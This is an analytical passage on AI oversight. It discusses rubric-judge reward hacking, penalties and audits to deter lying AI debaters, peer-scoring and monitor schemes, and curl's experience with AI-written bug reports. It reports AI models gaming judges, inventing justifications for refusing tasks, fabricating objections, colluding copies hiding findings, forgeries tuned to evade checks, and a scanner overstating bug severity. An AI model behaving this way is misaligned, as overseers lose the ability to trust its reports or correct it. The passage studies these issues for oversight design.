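Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on open-ended tasks against AI judges that scored answers with a list of criteria. Stronger judges reduced hacking but couldn't prevent it when the list left out important failings. In those cases, judges using the list preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model.

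Kenton and colleagues plan to extend debate to such tasks and suggest measuring progress with a more powerful model in place of the missing true answers. That model may share the judge's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model trained against a small judge learned to invent justifications for refusing its task. The larger model used as the standard of truth also gave it high scores, so a developer watching only those scores would have concluded that training was going well.

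## How an overseer can make lying costly again

A lie that takes no effort to tell can still have serious consequences for the liar if someone catches it. A witness can commit perjury in one sentence, but the threat of prison deters most witnesses. An overseer who can't make evidence harder to fabricate can therefore try to punish the lies that are discovered.

### Penalties that honest senders never pay

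*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that penalties can keep free signals honest even when interests conflict. In its simplest model, senders of different quality all want to look as good as possible. Claiming more than one's true quality is fatal, and any other claim is free. All senders therefore claim exactly their true quality, so receivers learn the truth and nobody is penalized. The penalty doesn't have to be fatal. If it rises steeply enough just above the truth, the penalty on honest senders can be arbitrarily small.

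Their main example is the black throat bib of male sparrows, which indicates how well a bird fights. A larger bib takes almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. Peahens can't punish a peacock for a misleading tail in the same way, because the genetic quality it advertises shows only later, in the offspring. Lachmann and his co-authors therefore expect free signals when the signaller and receiver have the same interests or the receiver can verify the claim, and costly signals otherwise. They expect punishment to be less effective in one-time encounters, or when the gain from deception exceeds the expected punishment. Penn and Számadó add that punishment is not a version of the handicap principle.

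Penalties have an advantage over production costs when fabrication is getting easier. A production cost protects honesty only until senders find an easier way to produce the signal, as job applicants did when they began using AI to write cover letters. Finding an easier way doesn't reduce a penalty that the receiver sets.

A penalty can also depend on what a whole message means. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a language with six words: "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". If each word carried its own penalty, the penalty for "two" would have to be large enough to deter people who need one goat from asking for two. It would then be too large for people to use "two" when asking for apples. A penalty for false requests avoids this problem, but a word limit in debate training doesn't.

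Punishment hurts honest senders more when receivers make mistakes. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, honest birds get into harmful fights too. The overseer therefore has to account for false alarms when setting the size of a fine.

### How large the fine has to be

Suppose a win is worth R to an AI debater and conceding is worth nothing. A check flags a share p of lies and, by mistake, a share f of true claims. If the check flags a claim, the debater loses the win and pays a fine F. Otherwise, the debater wins. On average, a lie earns (1 − p)R − pF and a true claim earns (1 − f)R − fF. Lying doesn't pay, and honesty still does, if

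(1 − p)/p ≤ F/R ≤ (1 − f)/f.

A suitable fine exists whenever the check flags lies at least as often as it flags true claims (p ≥ f). Even a check that flags only 10% of lies can therefore be enough. If it also flags 2% of true claims, the fine has to be between 9 and 49 times R.

The condition holds even if fabrication is free. If each lie cost c to produce, the smallest sufficient fine would fall by c/p. So when p is 10%, reducing the fabrication cost from R/2 to zero raises that fine from 4R to 9R.

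Honest debaters are sometimes fined by mistake, so the overseer should choose the smallest fine that deters lying. An honest debater then earns R(1 − f/p) on average.

| Lies flagged | True claims flagged | Smallest fine that deters lying | Largest fine at which honesty pays | Average earned by honesty at the smallest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | R | 49R | 0.96R |
| 10% | 2% | 9R | 49R | 0.80R |
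| 4% | 2% | 24R | 49R | 0.50R |
| 2% | 2% | 49R | 49R | 0 |
| 1% | 2% | 99R | 49R | No fine works |

In the earlier example of $12,000 grants, no report could persuade the funder once fabricating a trial cost $1,000 and running a real one cost $3,000. Suppose fabrication is now free, but the funder has a check that flags 10% of fabricated trials and 2% of real ones. A fine of $108,000 for flagged trials removes the gain from fabricating, and an honest researcher still gains $6,600 on average after paying for the trial. But one honest researcher in 50 would pay the fine, and few could afford it. A developer training an AI doesn't face this limit, because the fine is only subtracted from the AI's reward.

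### Where fines stop working

The calculation treats p as fixed, but a dishonest debater can learn to avoid whatever the check flags. Suppose the overseer sets the fine at 9R because the check flags 10% of lies. If the debater improves its forgeries until the check flags only 5%, each lie earns 0.5R on average. The overseer may not notice the drop, because an undetected lie looks like a true claim. Testing the check on planted lies would help only if the planted lies were as hard to detect as the debater's.

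If the check depends only on wording, forgers can keep improving their wording until p equals f, as in a purely verbal debate. p stays above f only if the check depends on something the forger can't change, such as whether the patients in a trial exist. A fine can make a small difference between p and f matter more, but only if the check already produces that difference.

For the fine to stop a debater from lying, the debater must also be able to concede or admit ignorance. If it has to defend a wrong answer, it does best to make a flag as unlikely as possible, whether the fine is R or 1,000R. Many debate experiments forbid concessions, so adding a fine to them wouldn't deter lies.

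Zero-sum scoring also gives debaters a reason to attack true claims. If one side's fine goes to the other, a debater who gets an opponent's claim flagged gains R + F instead of R. With a fine of 9R, the debater gains ten times as much, whether or not the claim was true. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic invented errors to win. If these false accusations raise f to the level of p, only a fine that leaves honest debaters with nothing can deter lying, and if f rises further, no fine can deter it.

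The overseer could keep the fine instead of giving it to the opponent, and could also fine false objections. If the check wrongly upholds one false objection in ten, a fine of R/9 is enough to make false objections unprofitable, because the objector incurs it nine times out of ten. This again requires a check whose result depends on the truth.

Rare, heavy fines are also hard to learn from. Suppose the overseer audits 1% of claims at random, and an audit exposes 90% of lies. The check then flags 0.9% of lies, so the fine has to be about 110R. There is a 40% chance that none of 100 lies gets flagged, and training then rewards all of them. Even with a fine twice as large as necessary, it would take about 1,800 lies for the average loss to stand out from chance by two standard errors. If the check flagged 10% of lies, about 160 would be enough. A developer who capped extreme rewards to keep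 training stable would also reduce the fine, and could make lying profitable again.

Finally, a fine deters only systems whose behaviour responds to it. If a model no longer receives rewards after training, a fine can deter it only through what it learned earlier. A model might also have a goal that outweighs the fine, such as getting a faulty program approved.

Bergemann and colleagues discuss several ways to understand an AI's preferences. These preferences could be whatever training has reinforced, or a shorthand for the consistent choices a system makes. On the second view, an overseer would have to learn from those choices how much a fine matters to the system, and that could change with the prompt.

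### Using one AI to discipline another

An overseer who can't check the truth may be able to use other AIs instead. Bergemann and colleagues prove several results of this kind, assuming that AIs respond to reward.

In peer scoring, an AI's reward depends on how its report compares with those of other AIs. Suppose two AIs inspect a bridge that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, neither finds a crack. If it is unsafe, exactly one of them does, with equal probability for each. Both want the bridge to open whatever its condition. The overseer opens it only if neither reports a crack, deducts from each AI's reward whatever that AI gains from the opening, and also gives each AI a score.

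| An AI's own report | Score if the other reports no crack | Score if the other reports a crack |
|---|---|---|
| No crack | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Crack | 1 | −1 |

An AI that finds a crack knows that the other AI found none. If the other is honest, reporting the crack earns 1 and hiding it earns 7/9. If an AI finds no crack, there is a two-thirds chance that the other found none either, so telling the truth earns 5/9 on average and inventing a crack earns 1/3. Each AI therefore does best by being honest if the other is honest, even though the overseer never inspects the bridge.

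The method can implement any rule that the AIs are able to follow, provided the scores can be as large as necessary. The proof also assumes that the overseer knows what each type of AI wants and what it believes about the others, and that different types have different beliefs.

Honesty is also only one of the possible equilibria. If one AI always reports a crack and the other never does, neither can gain by changing, and the overseer learns nothing from their reports. If both agreed never to report a crack, each would earn 7/9, more than the 2/3 they would average by being honest. Either could then do better by breaking the agreement, but copies of the same model might keep to it. Bergemann and his co-authors leave ruling out bad equilibria to future work. They cite an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which training with peer scores recovered most of the accuracy that language models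 had lost when fine-tuned to deceive.

Coupled rewards use disagreement between two AIs to correct their biases. Suppose two AIs each decide what share of a budget to spend. Both can observe the right share, θ, but without a penalty one would spend θ + 0.2 and the other θ − 0.2. The overseer knows only that their biases are equal and opposite. If it penalizes each AI by 4.5 times the square of the difference between their choices, one spends θ + 0.02 and the other θ − 0.02. A larger penalty would bring both closer to θ.

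The general result allows unequal biases, as long as they are opposed and the overseer knows exactly how one depends on the other. Without that knowledge, the method can fail. If the biases were +0.3 and −0.1, the same fine would lead the AIs to spend 0.12 and 0.08 too much. If both were +0.2, the AIs would agree on spending 0.2 too much and pay no fine. Two copies of one model could easily share a bias in this way. The method also requires AIs whose preferred choice depends on the truth, which rules out debaters who care only about winning.

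A weak AI can also monitor a stronger one. Suppose the strong AI knows θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and wants spending to be θ + b. The monitor doesn't know θ, but it can find out b, perhaps by reading the strong AI's reasoning. The monitor has a bias of its own and wants spending to be θ + 0.1. The table shows the human's average loss, measured as the squared distance between spending and θ.

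| What the monitor controls | Loss if the strong AI is unbiased | Loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to let the strong AI decide or spend a fixed 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| The range of amounts the strong AI can spend | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| The strong AI's reward for each amount | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that controls the reward can correct the strong AI's bias completely, but it replaces that bias with its own. Giving the monitor this control is best if there is more than about a 12% chance that b is 0.3 instead of zero. If the chance is below about 9%, the human does better with a monitor that can only approve or reject.

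Bergemann and his co-authors also found a way to remove the monitor's bias. The monitor reports a bias of b, and the strong AI pays a charge that exactly cancels a bias of that size. The strong AI can spend any amount from 0 to 1, or choose one of two amounts far outside that range, such as 1.8 or −0.8. The rewards for those two amounts tempt the strong AI only if the monitor's report was wrong.

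If b is 0.3, the monitor has an incentive to report 0.2, so that the strong AI still spends 0.1 too much. But that report would make the strong AI spend 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9. This would raise the monitor's average loss from 0.010 to 0.056, so the monitor reports the truth, and the strong AI spends θ. The overseer needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. As with the sparrows, nobody incurs the penalty if everyone is honest.

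However, honest mistakes also trigger it. If the monitor misjudged b by 0.05, the strong AI would choose an absurd amount 5% of the time, and the human's average loss would be about 0.036. With the same error, a monitor that controlled the reward freely would cause an average loss of about 0.013.

### Audits, limits and testable evidence

Overseers who can check some claims have simpler options. They can audit claims at random, limit how many claims each side makes, or admit only evidence that the judge can test.

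| Measure | Fabrication cost | Refutation cost | Checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits with fines | Unchanged, but liars risk a fine | Unchanged for each claim | Lower in total, because the judge checks fewer claims |
| Limit on the number of claims | Unchanged, but each lie uses up a turn | Lower in total | Lower in total |
| Only testable evidence | Higher, because a forgery has to pass the test | Lower, because a failed test refutes the claim | Lower for each claim |

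Suppose an audit exposes 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of true claims. With the smallest sufficient fine, an honest debater keeps about 99% of R on average whether the overseer audits every claim or one in 100, because the chance of exposing a lie (p) and the chance of flagging a true claim (f) fall in proportion. Auditing one claim in 100 cuts the overseer's checking by 99%, but the fine has to rise from 0.11R to 110R. Audits also require someone who can find the truth, so they can't help with questions that nobody can answer.

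Limiting claims reduces everyone's work, but it doesn't stop a liar from testing drafts in private, and it can leave an honest debater with too few turns.

Of these measures, only requiring testable evidence makes a convincing forgery harder to produce. But it also creates more work for the honest side and excludes true claims that no test can confirm.

### A flood of bug reports

Software projects have already had to deal with large numbers of claims that take little effort to make. Many projects pay a bounty to people who report security flaws, and someone has to check each report. Daniel Stenberg describes one such bounty in *The pressure* and earlier blog posts. He founded and leads curl, a free data-transfer tool with around 30 billion installations. From April 2019 to January 2026, curl's bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. The team used to confirm more than 15% of reports,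 but this fell below 5% in 2025 as many AI-written reports arrived. Stenberg wrote that the bounty made it too easy to be annoying "with little to no penalty".

Milder measures had failed. According to the news site LWN, curl asked those submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Anyone the project banned could open a new account the next day.

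A deposit that bad reporters forfeit works like a fine. The curl bug bounty paid about $1,150 per confirmed flaw on average, so a report with a 5% chance of being right was worth about $57. If reporters lost a $100 deposit whenever they were wrong, such a report would lose them about $38 on average, while a report with a 15% chance would still earn about $88. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen proposes a deposit of about this size, refunded to anyone who made an honest mistake.

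The security platform Cantina already has such a system. According to its *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, reporters lose their deposit for spam, AI-generated reports or deliberately exaggerated severity, but not for honest reports that turn out to be invalid. This keeps the false-alarm rate low if Cantina can tell these cases apart. Another platform, Sherlock, rules out refunds for publicly known bugs in its *Platform Rules*, so a researcher who unknowingly reports one could lose the deposit. Cohen also warns that fraudulent programmes could collect deposits and never pay a bounty. One reader suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity, which would remove the incentive to reject valid reports.

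Stenberg decided against charging reporters, partly because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. Instead, curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. The number of reports fell substantially, although the project's move to a different reporting site may have contributed.

In March, the number of reports surged again, but their quality was much better. By late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, about twice the 2025 rate. Fines for lying would have done little to reduce the number, because most of these reporters had found something real. The bottleneck was now checking the reports, and Stenberg was spending almost every day on it.

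The team responded by limiting the work and accepted no reports in July, a pause that Stenberg (2026) called "fine" in *What the bliss taught us*. The team had feared a flood of delayed reports, but only seven arrived in the first week, including one confirmed flaw, according to Stenberg's weekly update of August 8, 2026. He had reported the same numbers in his update of April 11, 2026.

Since late October, curl has handled less serious reports in public so that more people can help assess them, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts. He also asks reporters for a reproducer, a program the team can run to trigger the flaw. In September, a report from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which searches open-source software for flaws, included one. Within hours, the team confirmed the flaw, one of curl's worst in a long time.

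A report can identify a real bug and still exaggerate its importance. In November, the same scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports had identified a real problem but most of those had overstated it. Three others weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong, because its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described. Even when a reproducer shows that a bug exists, people still have to decide whether it matters.

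By then, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as its bounty programme had in nearly seven years. When Stenberg described the scanner's findings, the team still hadn't dealt with 11 of the bugs.
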